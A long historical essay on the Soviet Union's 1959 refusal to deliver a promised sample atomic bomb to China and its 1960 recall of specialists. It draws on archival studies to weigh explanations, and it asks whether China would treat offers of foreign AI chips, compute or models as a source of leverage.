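# The Soviet Withdrawal of Nuclear Aid to China in 1959–60 and Chinese Views of Offered AI Access

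## The Sino-Soviet alliance, the bomb promise and the question about AI

In the second half of the 1950s the Soviet Union helped the People's Republic of China build a nuclear industry and, for a time, work toward a nuclear weapon. In the New Defense Technical Accord, a secret agreement of 15 October 1957 ("the 1957 accord"), Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb with blueprints, known as the teaching model. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told Beijing that it would not send the teaching model for the time being, and it never did. In the summer of 1960 it recalled all Soviet specialists from China. China continued without them and exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

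*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, observes that Chinese histories of the nuclear program concentrate on what the country built alone after Moscow broke its promise. Official accounts conclude that a country that depends on foreign technology gives others a weakness to exploit. That lesson bears on artificial intelligence today. If an American company or the US government offered China access to AI models or the computing power that runs them, would Chinese leaders see a useful service or a means of pressuring them later?

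### The alliance and its two leaders

Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic in October 1949 and left for Moscow that winter to negotiate with Joseph Stalin. On 14 February 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, and his Soviet counterpart Andrei Vyshinsky signed a treaty of alliance. Its six articles, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance* (1950), bound the two states for thirty years. If Japan or any state allied with Japan attacked one of them, the other had to come to its aid "with all the means at its disposal". They also promised to give each other "all possible economic assistance", respect each other's sovereignty and stay out of each other's domestic affairs. The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, though Shen and Xia read the phrase about "all means" as a deliberate Soviet allusion to nuclear protection.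 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Conclusion of the "Sino-Soviet Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance"*, still describes the alliance as having been of great significance to the security of both countries, so official Chinese memory of the Soviet connection is not uniformly bitter.

Soviet help under the alliance went well beyond weapons. In the spring of 1958 alone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, Soviet aid went into Chinese factories for antibiotics, radio components and wireless receivers. The specialists whom Moscow withdrew in 1960 likewise worked across the whole economy.

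Stalin died in March 1953, and Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed him. Khrushchev led the stronger state and the senior communist party, but Mao had led a revolution to victory and did not regard him as his superior. According to Sinica's *This Week in China's History*, Mao criticized Khrushchev in ways he would never have tried with Stalin. *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, retells a story that Mao once received Khrushchev in his private swimming pool, knowing that his guest could not swim. Mao nevertheless wanted Soviet technology, and Khrushchev wanted the Chinese party's backing at home and among the other communist parties. Archival research is needed to establish how far that need explains Khrushchev's nuclear generosity.

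When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. The request surprised Khrushchev, who replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that a Chinese nuclear program would use up money the country needed for development. He offered a small research reactor instead.

### What a bomb program needs

A country with a research reactor still has much to do before it can build a bomb. Shen and Xia estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union each took five to seven years to turn basic nuclear technology into a weapon, and both began with far more industry than China had.

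Making a uranium bomb starts with finding and mining uranium ore. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the bomb's chain reaction, so engineers must raise that share through a process called enrichment. The plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, was to use gaseous diffusion, in which engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules carrying the lighter uranium-235 get through slightly more readily, and after very many passes the gas is rich enough for a weapon. Under the 1957 accord, Moscow agreed to sell China enrichment equipment and to supply the first hexafluoride.

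A bomb can also use plutonium. Uranium fuel in a reactor slowly produces plutonium, which chemists then separate from the spent fuel. China began a plutonium complex at Jiuquan, stopped work on it after the Soviet specialists left, and got its first weapons-grade plutonium there only in September 1968. The 1964 bomb therefore used enriched uranium from Lanzhou.

China needed a weapon design as well as bomb material. Its first device worked by implosion, in which conventional explosives arranged around the core fire together and squeeze it until a runaway chain reaction begins. Making the inward blast even enough is a hard problem in physics and precision manufacture, and the teaching model would have helped most directly with this part of the work. In November 1963 Chinese scientists tested the whole assembly without its uranium core. China also built a site at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert,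 to test the complete device.

China had very few people trained for this work. In January 1955 Zhou Enlai told the State Council, China's cabinet, that atomic work would need at least 300 to 500 specialists and that the country did not have them. Fifteen months later the party leadership ordered a little over 10,000 people into the effort within the year, including 2,462 new university graduates and 5,055 workers. Shen and Xia print both documents. Most of these recruits had to learn the work from scratch, many from Soviet teachers. Such training is called know-how transfer, and it leaves the recipient able to run, repair and improve a technology even if the supplier withdraws, since the supplier cannot take back what people have learned as it can take back equipment.

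### From the 1955 decision to the 1964 test

Most of the dates below come from Shen and Xia. The date for the first enriched uranium comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1955 | Chinese party leaders approve a nuclear weapons program, code name 02 |
| 15 October 1957 | China and the Soviet Union sign the 1957 accord |
| 29 September 1958 | A follow-up agreement sets 1959 or 1960 as the target for completing the Soviet-aided projects |
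| 20 June 1959 | The Soviet Central Committee writes to Beijing that it is holding back the teaching model; Zhou Enlai receives the letter on 26 June |
| 16–18 July 1960 | Moscow notifies Beijing that it is withdrawing all its specialists |
| 23 August 1960 | By this date every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry has gone home |
| January 1964 | The Lanzhou plant produces its first highly enriched uranium |
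| 16 October 1964 | China explodes a 22-kiloton device on a tower at Lop Nur |

Sources differ slightly on the date of the notification in the July 1960 entry. A statement in *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, which Taiwan Today reprinted, dated it to 16 July and put the number of experts due to leave within a month at 1,300 or more. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960) is dated 18 July, as is a letter in which Khrushchev (1960) explained the decision to fellow communists outside China and enclosed a copy of the note. Moscow had already recalled the nuclear specialists at the Institute of Atomic Energy in June, and five engineers installing equipment at Lanzhou had left on 8 July.

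More seriously, many accounts confuse the withholding of the bomb with the departure of the specialists, treating them as a single act that ended Soviet nuclear aid in 1959. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History does this, and the Chinese government did something close to it during its public quarrel with Moscow in 1963. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) quotes a government statement of 15 August 1963 saying that the Soviet Union "unilaterally tore up" the 1957 accord on 20 June 1959.

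In 1959 the Soviet Central Committee declined to hand over the sample bomb and its design data while talks on a nuclear test ban continued in Geneva, and put off a decision for about two years. But it proposed that Soviet experts meanwhile concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry, including the production of bomb material (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Even the archive's own summary, that Soviet nuclear assistance "must cease", overstates this refusal. The Soviet Union recalled its experts in a separate decision a year later, which covered military and civilian experts of every kind.

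Beijing had some grounds for its version. The teaching model was the item in the accord closest to an actual weapon, and the postponement became permanent. Shen and Xia also describe Moscow stalling or refusing Chinese nuclear requests from late 1959 on. But the order of events affects what we can learn from the episode. In July 1959, with Soviet engineers still at work in China, Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge that the country would now build the bomb itself and allowed eight years for it. The program's later code name, Project 596, stands for June 1959. China therefore committed itself to going on alone after Moscow refused to deliver something new, about a year before Moscow withdrew help that China was already using.

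### Four forms of AI access

The same difference between a refused delivery and a withdrawn service can arise with AI access, depending on what the supplier offers. A supplier can sell chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models, and the buyer then owns the chips. It can rent out compute, meaning time on chips in a data center it controls. It can let customers send questions to a model online and receive answers without ever holding the model itself. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download and run.

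Rented compute and online models are revocable access because the supplier can end the service at any time, as Moscow could withdraw its engineers. A chip normally keeps working after a dispute, although its owner may not get the next generation, and a supplier can't recall a model file that has already been copied. None of the four automatically includes know-how transfer. The Chinese physicists kept what their Soviet colleagues had taught them, but a firm that rents the best model in the world may still not know how to train one.

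### Three claims that need separating

The usual argument linking the Soviet withdrawal to AI is that the withdrawal taught China that dependence is dangerous, that this lesson still guides Chinese decisions, and that Chinese leaders therefore see offers of AI access as leverage, which the supplier could use to extract concessions by threatening to cut off access. Each claim could be true while the others were false, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

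The claim that the withdrawal taught the lesson is causal, so it requires Chinese leaders to have thought or acted differently afterwards. Relevant evidence includes party texts from before and after 1959 and archival records of what leaders told one another. Technical records of the damage and the later fortunes of Chinese steel plants that lost Soviet help are also relevant, because a more damaging cutoff teaches a stronger lesson. The early evidence is mixed. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran the missile program, told a meeting in October 1956 that China would proceed "with or without the Soviet aid". In November 1959, after the letter, he recommended relying mainly on China's own efforts and treating foreign aid as secondary. The two positions are close enough to suggest that the withdrawal hardened an existing preference. But a year after the first remark, Nie led the delegation that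 negotiated the 1957 accord, and he was pleased to get so much Soviet help, which is unlikely if he was already convinced it was a trap.

Establishing whether the lesson still guides decisions requires present-day evidence. Speeches and expert writing can show that the episode is remembered, but politicians also cite history to justify policies they chose for other reasons. China's conduct is better evidence, particularly whether it spends money to maintain a domestic alternative when a foreign product is better, cheaper and freely available, which economists and strategists call hedging. Even then, American restrictions on chip exports would have to be ruled out as the cause, since they are recent and painful enough that people could have learned the danger of dependence from them without ever hearing of Project 596.

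The claim about AI offers is the hardest to establish, mainly because the word "therefore" makes it a causal claim. Bargaining theory can indicate when a threat to end access would win concessions and when it would fail, and Chinese reactions to actual chips, cloud services and models show how buyers and officials behave. Neither shows on its own whether memory of the Soviet withdrawal causes that behavior. An official with no interest in the 1950s can see that the owner of a data center can cut off access to it. An official who grew up on the story of the Soviet betrayal might still be content to download an open-weight model, since its developer cannot take it back.

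## What the archives show about the promise and its withdrawal

### Khrushchev's need for Mao

Khrushchev had good reasons to refuse Mao a bomb in October 1954. The Soviet leadership wanted to remain the only nuclear power in the communist bloc, and it had begun to take arms control seriously. That April Khrushchev had received a report, based on the views of the physicist Igor Kurchatov and other scientists, that a war with hydrogen bombs could make life on earth impossible. But he still had rivals to succeed Stalin, and Shen and Xia argue that he offered the research reactor to win Mao's backing against them. He made the offer only weeks after China began shelling Jinmen, a small island off its coast where Taiwan's Nationalist government kept troops. The shelling set off a crisis in which the United States threatened China with nuclear attack, but this did not deter him.

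For almost three years Moscow helped China with peaceful uses of nuclear energy but avoided helping it build a bomb. Ivan Arkhipov, who headed the Soviet specialists in China, recalled that his hosts repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn how to make bomb material, and that Moscow declined to respond. When Beijing asked for comprehensive help with missiles in August 1956, it got places for fifty students, plus some teachers and teaching materials. In March 1957 Moscow made a slightly better offer of five specialists and two sample missiles of an old type. Shen and Xia connect the improvement to China's help in handling the crises in Poland and Hungary in the autumn of 1956.

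In June 1957 Khrushchev came close to losing his position, but the Soviet Central Committee expelled his opponents as an "anti-party group". On 5 July he sent Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, to China to sound out Mao, who supported Khrushchev. Nie Rongzhen had asked Arkhipov in June for help with atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov had said that he must wait for instructions. Beijing asked again in July, and by 22 July Arkhipov could tell Nie that Moscow was willing. Nie then led a delegation of more than forty people to Moscow, where the Soviet official in charge of foreign trade liaison told him that the USSR had never offered such an agreement before.

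The timing is suggestive but circumstantial. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev himself made the decision, in order to repay Mao, but they infer this from the order of events, not from a record of his reasoning. Alexander Pantsov and Nikita Pivovarov, who used Russian party files for a Wilson Center study of the 1958 negotiations, date his decision to the spring of 1957, before the June challenge. If they are right, gratitude for Mao's support that summer may have increased or sped up the aid, but it cannot have been the original reason for it.

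The political scientist Walter Clemens noticed a related difficulty long before the archives opened. In *Moscow and Arms Control*, Clemens (1965) wondered why Khrushchev would concede so much after he had already beaten his rivals. He suggested that Khrushchev still needed Mao's support at the conference of communist parties in Moscow that November, where Polish and other East European leaders wanted more independence. Mao surprised them there by championing the formula of a socialist camp "headed by the Soviet Union". This explanation works with either date for the decision and keeps Shen and Xia's main point that Khrushchev offered nuclear aid in return for political support.

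### What Moscow promised

Shen and Xia take the terms of the 1957 accord from a published chronology of Nie's life, an official history of the nuclear industry and other Chinese memoirs and biographies. The Soviet Union undertook to:

- help China build a complete atomic industry, including research on the atomic bomb and its production;
- provide the teaching model, the enrichment equipment and the first uranium hexafluoride;
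- deliver enough shore-based anti-ship missile equipment for two companies before April 1959, and help the Chinese navy form a missile unit;
- assist with missile research, missile production and launcher design, and provide sample missiles and technical documents before the end of 1961;
- send technical specialists to help with missile production;
- help design a test site and train people to carry out an atomic test.

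Moscow refused to hand over technical material on nuclear-powered submarines, but the Chinese leaders were satisfied. Before Nie signed, Defense Minister Peng Dehuai and chief economic planner Li Fuchun met the heads of the defense industry, who agreed that the Soviet draft covered everything China needed.

The supplementary agreement of 29 September 1958 described the individual projects in more detail. Soviet officials signed it five weeks into the second Jinmen crisis. This timing complicates historians' most common explanation, that the crisis turned Khrushchev against nuclear aid.

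China reciprocated Soviet nuclear aid partly with diplomatic support. In December 1957 it publicly endorsed a Soviet proposal that the nuclear powers suspend testing for two or three years. By October 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left, its foreign ministry was telling Chinese embassies that China could not accept Khrushchev's disarmament plans. Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* treats this reversal as the end of an exchange. Arkhipov's recollections suggest the exchange was less straightforward. He wrote that in 1958 Moscow asked China to back a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons and got no answer. When Moscow asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of such weapons, Beijing replied curtly that it expected the Soviet Union to honor its agreements, including those on equipment for making the "final products".

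In April 1958, Khrushchev asked China to help limit the number of nuclear powers, which conflicted with his promise to help China become one. On 4 April he wrote to Zhou Enlai asking him to support a halt to testing, arguing that agreement would become more complicated once countries beyond the existing three had nuclear weapons. On 24 April he confirmed the promise in another letter to Zhou, naming the Soviet agency that would deliver the teaching model and assuring him that it would do so quickly.

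### The quarrels of 1958

Two naval projects caused the first serious trouble. On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed that the two countries build a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. The Soviet Union would pay 70 percent of the estimated cost of 110 million rubles. The Chinese military had suggested such a station the previous November, and Mao wanted one, but only if China paid for it and owned it. Peng Dehuai twice told Malinovsky so, and Moscow eventually gave way.

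The second dispute began on 28 June, when Zhou asked for help in building submarines and surface ships. Khrushchev sent his ambassador, Pavel Yudin, to discuss the request, and on the evening of 21 July Yudin told Mao that Moscow proposed a joint fleet, shared equally and based along the Chinese coast. Mao was furious. He compared the idea to the joint companies that Stalin had set up in China, and asked whether Moscow would refuse to help at all if China rejected joint management. The next day he lectured Yudin for another five hours. Khrushchev always maintained that Yudin had garbled the message. Pantsov and Pivovarov, who reconstruct these meetings in detail, cannot establish what instructions Khrushchev had given Yudin.

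Mao's question to Yudin accused the Soviet Union of using aid to extract control. He asked it eleven months before Moscow held back the teaching model, and his suspicion came from his dealings with Stalin. The events of 1959 and 1960 therefore cannot have been the source of this fear of dependence, whatever else they taught the Chinese leadership.

Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair the damage. He denied that the Soviet leadership had ever meant to create a joint fleet, and by his own account he apologized as much as he could. He also offered to take home all the Soviet specialists, because Mao had complained about some of them. The offer was serious. Notes from the Presidium, the top body of the Soviet party, record that its members were surprised and offended by Mao's complaints a week earlier and had already discussed withdrawing the advisers or reducing their number.

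On 23 August Chinese artillery opened fire on Jinmen again. Beijing had not consulted Moscow, although the alliance made Moscow share the risk, and Khrushchev complained to Mao that an ally did not know what China would do the next day. Moscow was not entirely surprised, however. In mid-July an American news agency had reported that China was planning an operation against Taiwan, and the Soviet foreign ministry had wanted its ambassador, Yudin, to warn Chinese leaders against it. Khrushchev and Mikoyan asked that Yudin, who already had a hard conversation ahead of him, not be given this extra task. In September, during the crisis, the Soviet government twice declared publicly that its nuclear weapons protected China.

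A smaller episode during the crisis annoyed Khrushchev at least as much. Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, new American air-to-air missiles, over Zhejiang province, and one landed without exploding. Soviet advisers reported it, and Moscow asked to examine it. The Chinese at first did not answer, then said they were still studying it. Khrushchev retaliated by withdrawing an offer of research and development materials for the R-12, an intermediate-range missile. When the Sidewinder reached the Soviet Union some months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing, and Soviet engineers could not tell whether the Chinese had lost it or kept it.

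Shen and Xia date Khrushchev's final decision to break the promise of the teaching model to the Sidewinder affair. Their source is Khrushchev's memoirs, and in retirement he had reasons to present the decision as a response to Chinese bad faith. His son Sergei gives a more detailed account, in which Khrushchev consulted Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear industry, and concluded that China might still have the R-12 but that the offer of the bomb "must be reconsidered". In Sergei's account, Khrushchev thought that if relations did not improve, the later China mastered atomic technology, the better.

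### A storeroom and some railcars

Moscow did not tell Beijing about any of this. It asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the teaching model, and when they had, Soviet officials said it was not secure enough. The Chinese tightened security, and Soviet inspectors approved the result. In October 1958 Moscow replied to a Chinese inquiry that the model and its technical documents would come, but the deadline passed and neither arrived.

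According to a Russian oral history that the magazine *Itogi* published in 1996, workers had loaded the teaching model and its papers into two or three sealed railcars about half a year before the matter was settled. Security men guarded the cars day and night, but nobody gave the order to move or unload them. After repeated inquiries from the Chinese and from Soviet specialists in China, Aleksandr Churin, Slavsky's first deputy, telephoned the Central Committee and asked for a decision. Khrushchev called a special meeting and decided not to ship the bomb.

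The storeroom story comes from the official Chinese history of the nuclear industry, and the railcar story comes from Russian recollections more than thirty years after the event. Neither source is ideal, but they come from opposite sides of the quarrel and their accounts are consistent. The Soviet nuclear ministry prepared to deliver the bomb, while the political leadership withheld permission without admitting that it had changed its mind. China therefore spent months meeting conditions that would not have secured delivery.

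### The letter of 20 June 1959

The Soviet Central Committee put its refusal in writing as a Chinese delegation was about to leave for Moscow to negotiate. The Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes a translation of the letter, made from the copy in the Chinese foreign ministry's files. Most of the letter concerns the test-ban talks in Geneva between the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. The Committee reported that the three governments had agreed on most articles of a treaty. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested a compromise under which each country would accept a fixed number of inspections a year. Moscow had agreed to it, and President Eisenhower, after first refusing, was now willing to study it. A summit meeting was also approaching.

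China's minister for the nuclear industry had asked for the sample bomb during this period. If Western governments learned that Moscow was supplying one, the Soviet leaders wrote, they "may seriously wreck all the efforts" of the socialist countries to reduce tension. So Moscow was withholding aid it had promised an ally in order to protect an agreement it hoped to make with that ally's main enemy. China had no seat at the Geneva talks and could not influence whether they succeeded. A buyer of foreign AI could find itself in the same position, however well it behaved, if its supplier's government negotiated limits on the technology with another country.

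The Soviet leaders presented the two-year delay as harmless. They argued that China would not need the full set of weapon data until it had produced bomb material, which Soviet experts in China thought would take at least two years. The estimate was sound, since China produced no highly enriched uranium until January 1964. But designers can study how a bomb works before they have the uranium, and the delay deprived China's designers of that time.

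A later passage in the letter makes the delay look much less temporary. Moscow warned that if the powers signed a permanent test ban, a Chinese nuclear test would probably give the West grounds to abandon the treaty and blame the Soviet Union. Moscow was promising to reconsider in two years, but if a ban was signed by then, it would have a stronger reason to refuse than it had in 1959. The objection would disappear only if the Geneva talks failed. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that the Soviet leadership now hoped China would never test a bomb.

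In the final paragraph, the Soviet leaders offered a substitute, writing that if war came, Soviet nuclear weapons would strike back at any aggressor and protect the whole socialist camp. Khrushchev had made much the same offer in 1954, and Mao had not wanted it. The Chinese government had decided it needed its own bomb, and Soviet protection was another form of dependence because Moscow would decide whether and when to provide it.

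The letter contradicts another claim in China's statement of August 1963, that Moscow broke the accord when there was "not yet the slightest sign" of a test-ban treaty. The letter was largely about such a treaty, and the Chinese foreign ministry had it in its files.

The test ban was a real concern for Moscow, which had halted its own tests in March 1958 and asked China for support. A leak about the bomb would certainly have embarrassed Soviet negotiators. But the test ban cannot be the whole explanation for the withdrawal, because the Soviet side had been inventing obstacles for months and, according to Sergei Khrushchev, his father had already tied the bomb to the state of relations with China. In the spring of 1960, members of a Soviet delegation hinted to Chinese trade negotiators that the Soviet Union ought to honor the agreement but that "someone", meaning Khrushchev, disagreed. The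 letter contains no complaint about Jinmen, the Sidewinder or the fleet. The test ban gave Khrushchev a respectable reason to do what he probably wanted to do anyway, and it spared him from telling Mao that he no longer trusted him.

### A warning before the break

Shen and Xia maintain that Khrushchev first meant the suspension only as a warning, not as an end to all military aid. They cite a naval agreement of 2 February 1959, which he allowed to go ahead while he was still angry about the Sidewinder. Moscow agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel, two types of missile, and technical blueprints and devices for 51 kinds of equipment, with permission for China to manufacture them. The agreement shows that he could be generous to China in one field while punishing it in another. However, it came more than four months before the letter, so it is weak evidence of his intentions in June.

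The specialists Khrushchev sent afterwards are better evidence that he had not decided on a complete break. While the leadership was discussing whether to suspend delivery of the bomb, the Central Committee's secretariat approved a proposal to send more defense specialists and professors to China. In September 1959 Khrushchev personally signed the order sending six of them for one or two years. Their subjects included multi-stage rockets, missile guidance computers and infrared technology, which the missing Sidewinder part used.

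Beijing was not looking for a break either. Wang's *The Quarrelling Brothers* uses documents from Jiangsu's provincial archives to show that in February 1959 Chinese officials received instructions, in a paper Mao had revised himself, to defer to the Soviet Union's leading position in the socialist camp. Wang argues that the Chinese leadership kept hoping to repair relations until early 1961 because it thought only the United States would gain from a split. This makes it harder to read June 1959 as the moment China learned never to rely on Moscow. After the Soviet refusal that month, the leadership decided it would have to build the bomb alone, but it kept using Soviet help wherever it could still get it.

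If the suspension was a warning, it did not work. Khrushchev and Mao quarreled heatedly in October 1959, and Soviet officials became steadily less helpful. Aleksandr Savel'ev, a missile general who went to China that autumn, had orders to lecture only on equipment that China already had. When he asked whether he could say more, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions. In December the KGB, the Soviet security service, received a complaint that Chinese scientists had tried to get secret information from a visiting Soviet academician while showing him little of their own laboratories. On 16 March 1960 the Central Committee's secretariat approved stricter rules on what Soviet specialists could disclose abroad, so an expert could now stay in China but be of very little use.

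Nie reported to Mao on 3 July 1960 that Moscow was delaying or ignoring what it had agreed to provide and was already refusing to share defense technology. He did not expect that to change until the two parties settled their political differences. He thought that China's staff in Moscow, by repeatedly pressing their requests, had made China look desperate for Soviet help and made the Soviet side "even more cocky and more controlling". He understood that showing this need gave Moscow leverage, so he told the staff to ask lightly and drop the subject if refused. He also told them to keep a record of what the Soviet Union owed.

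### The recall of summer 1960

The nuclear specialists began leaving before Moscow announced anything. Besides those at the Institute of Atomic Energy and at Lanzhou, eight specialists at the Beijing Institute of Nuclear Engineering Design received orders on 6 July to go home early.

On 11 July, about a week before the formal general notification came, Zhou Enlai set out how China should respond. In *Some Remarks by Zhou Enlai on a Report by Nie Rongzhen* (Zhou, 1960), which Shen and Xia reproduce, he wrote that China should warmly see off specialists whose contracts had ended and send no one home early. If Moscow wanted to withdraw people before their contracts expired, China should try once to keep them. If Moscow removed them without asking, China should express its regret. Zhou also wanted China to go on making some requests, because he feared that making none might have "unintended consequences".

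The Soviet government's note, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes from a copy in the East German party archive, lists grievances about how China treated Soviet citizens and does not mention Geneva or the bomb. Chinese officials had pressed a Russian-language anthology on them, *Long Live Leninism*, containing views the Soviet party rejected. On 19 May the office director of an electrical research institute in Guangzhou had invited its Soviet experts to discuss the book. Two senior Chinese officers had used a meeting with Soviet military experts to argue about war and peace. The Soviet government also complained that Chinese officials ignored the experts' advice and had made a show of burning documents the experts had prepared, and it gave credence to reports that the Chinese were spying on them. For these reasons, it said, the specialists, including the military ones, would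 leave "in accordance with their own wishes".

Khrushchev (1960) gave the East German leadership the same account in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*. He told them that about 1,500 Soviet specialists were working in China under impossible conditions, and that their Chinese colleagues loudly dismissed their advice as outdated and conservative. Pantsov and Pivovarov put the number of specialists at 2,419 in 1958, so it had already fallen considerably before the recall.

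The Soviet government said in the note that it had offered to withdraw the specialists in late 1956 or early 1957 and again in 1958, and that China had asked to keep them each time. The Presidium's notes and the Beijing talks bear out the second offer. The claim that the specialists left by their "own wishes" is much less convincing, given the orders that reached the engineers in Beijing on 6 July. Many specialists may well have resented the political lectures, but individual requests to go home do not explain why Moscow withdrew everyone from every sector within weeks.

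The Soviet government also made no demands in the note. It did not offer to leave the specialists in place if China withdrew the anthology, stopped the political discussions or changed its line on war and peace. It closed by saying it hoped Beijing would correctly understand the decision. By July 1960 Khrushchev was punishing China rather than using the specialists as leverage, because a threat works only while the other side can still do something to prevent it.

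Mao's first recorded response suggests that he clearly understood how the aid affected China's bargaining position. On 18 July he told a party meeting at Beidaihe that the Soviet people had helped China for a decade and that China must not forget it. He said it was fine that Khrushchev would not give China advanced technology, because if he had, "it would have been a difficult debt to repay". Mao had just lost something he wanted and so had reason to present the loss as a good thing, but the remark agrees with what he had told Yudin two years before, when he still expected the bomb.

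### Why Moscow changed course

Historians who have tried to explain the reversal disagree mainly about what Khrushchev feared. Victor Gobarev, whose 1999 article Shen and Xia set out to revise, saw him as the last romantic believer in world revolution, who gave China the technology out of conviction and stopped when he realized Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet arms-control diplomat, wrote that Khrushchev feared China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. Morton Halperin, writing in 1967 and using mainly published English-language sources, focused on the link between nuclear aid and the test-ban negotiations. Clemens also emphasized arms control. He thought China's growing hostility pushed Moscow toward accommodation with the West, and that this outweighed Moscow's wish to keep its ally.

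Shen and Xia attribute both the aid and its end to Khrushchev's political position. He traded nuclear technology for Mao's support when he was weak, and no longer needed to once he was secure. Khrushchev then saw in the Jinmen crisis, which Shen and Xia call the last straw, how far apart the two countries' foreign policies were.

Their account explains the aid better than Gobarev's, because a romantic would have had no reason to ignore Chinese requests for the bomb until 1957. It is less complete on the withdrawal. Khrushchev's position was already strong in March 1958, when he became head of government as well as party leader, yet in April he promised to deliver the teaching model quickly. Security at home allowed him to break the promise but does not explain why he wanted to. Timerbaev's explanation fills much of that gap, since Jinmen was the kind of crisis in which China could have pulled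 the Soviet Union into a war. In November 1957 Mao had told the Moscow conference that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. The speech shocked Khrushchev, but the aid continued, and he reacted only when Mao attacked Jinmen without telling him.

The archives support Halperin's and Clemens's emphasis on the test ban in one respect: the letter of June 1959 shows that Moscow gave the test ban as its official reason in private as well as in public. But the test-ban talks and the quarrel with China ran through the same months, so the timing doesn't establish which mattered more. There is less evidence for Gobarev's argument that Moscow feared a Chinese bomb aimed at it. Neither the letter nor the note mentions this fear, although Khrushchev would hardly have put it in a letter to Mao.

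Soviet writers blamed Beijing. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970* describes 1960 as the year when "nationalist forces" came to dominate the Chinese leadership and cut its ties with the socialist countries. This account fits poorly with Wang's evidence and Zhou's instructions, which show Chinese leaders trying to preserve the relationship on terms they could accept.

A record of the meeting at which Khrushchev decided against shipping the bomb might settle some of these questions, but Shen and Xia rely on his memoirs for their account of it. The Soviet party files they cite for 1959 and 1960 concern sending specialists and protecting secrets. The Chinese party documents come largely from a party history journal, whose editors chose what to print and in one case removed a whole section. Khrushchev is also a poor witness. He claimed that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from China, which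 Shen and Xia show to be an exaggeration, and Pantsov and Pivovarov show that he lied to Mao in July 1958 about whether he had seen the letter proposing the radio station. Historians can follow what each government told the other almost day by day, but they depend on what Khrushchev, his son and his former officials chose to recount to explain why he acted as he did.

One of those officials, Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, called withholding the teaching model a "blunder" in his memoirs. In his view, Moscow acted too late to prevent a Chinese bomb and, by refusing, gave up all its bargaining power over Beijing. He wrote with hindsight and slightly overstated the second point. In June 1959 Moscow still had specialists throughout the Chinese nuclear industry and equipment that China badly needed, and it could have bargained with both for another year, until the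 recall ended its remaining leverage. But after Moscow broke its most important promise, Beijing trusted the others less, and the Chinese leadership decided within weeks to plan without them.

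## What the Soviets delivered and what China finished alone

Brezhnev's judgment that Moscow acted too late depends on how much China already had when Soviet help ended. The official Chinese history of the nuclear industry, translated in part in the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), describes Chinese engineers finishing the work after an ally deserted them. Ichikawa's *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (2019) uses letters by leading Soviet nuclear scientists and the recollections of Soviet specialists to argue that historians have accepted this story too readily. Participants on both sides had reputations to protect, so their concessions are more useful than their boasts.

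The table draws mainly on the official history and on Shen and Xia.

| Stage | What arrived | What Moscow withheld or left unfinished | What China had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Geologists, mining technology and equipment | No major refusal on record | Run the mines, from 1956 |
| Research reactor | Reactor, cyclotron, fuel | Original designs, according to Liu and Liu | Continue research without new Soviet equipment after June 1960 |
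| Enrichment at Lanzhou | Plant design and main equipment | Some components, the first uranium hexafluoride | Make both, then start the plant |
| Reactor fuel and plutonium | Help with the early stages | Most of the production line | Build the fuel plant, reactor and separation works |
| Weapon design | Lectures on a 1951 bomb, early plans for a research base | Teaching model, blueprints, newer designs | Calculate, build and test its own device |
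| Missiles | R-2 and air-defense missiles, with instructors | R-12 materials | Copy old types and develop new ones |
| Test site | Advice on design and construction | No specific refusal on record | Finish the site and run the test |

### Uranium, a reactor and the physicists

Under an accord of 20 January 1955, the two countries prospected for uranium together. China ran the mines with Soviet technology and equipment, kept the ore it needed and sold the rest to the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia found in Chinese foreign ministry files that in July 1956 Moscow itself proposed to withdraw its investment and leave China in charge, while its experts stayed and it went on selling equipment. This suggests that Moscow was not mainly after the ore, although Ichikawa thinks it had a vital interest in it.

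On 29 April 1954, Igor Kurchatov and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the Soviet nuclear industry, proposed sending China a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for physics experiments. Khrushchev did not offer China the reactor until October. In their letter, which Ichikawa quotes, Kurchatov and Malyshev presented the plan as a reply to American nuclear aid in Western Europe. They noted that even the most powerful equipment they proposed would yield no more than five grams of plutonium a day. That is less than two kilograms a year, too little for a serious weapons program.

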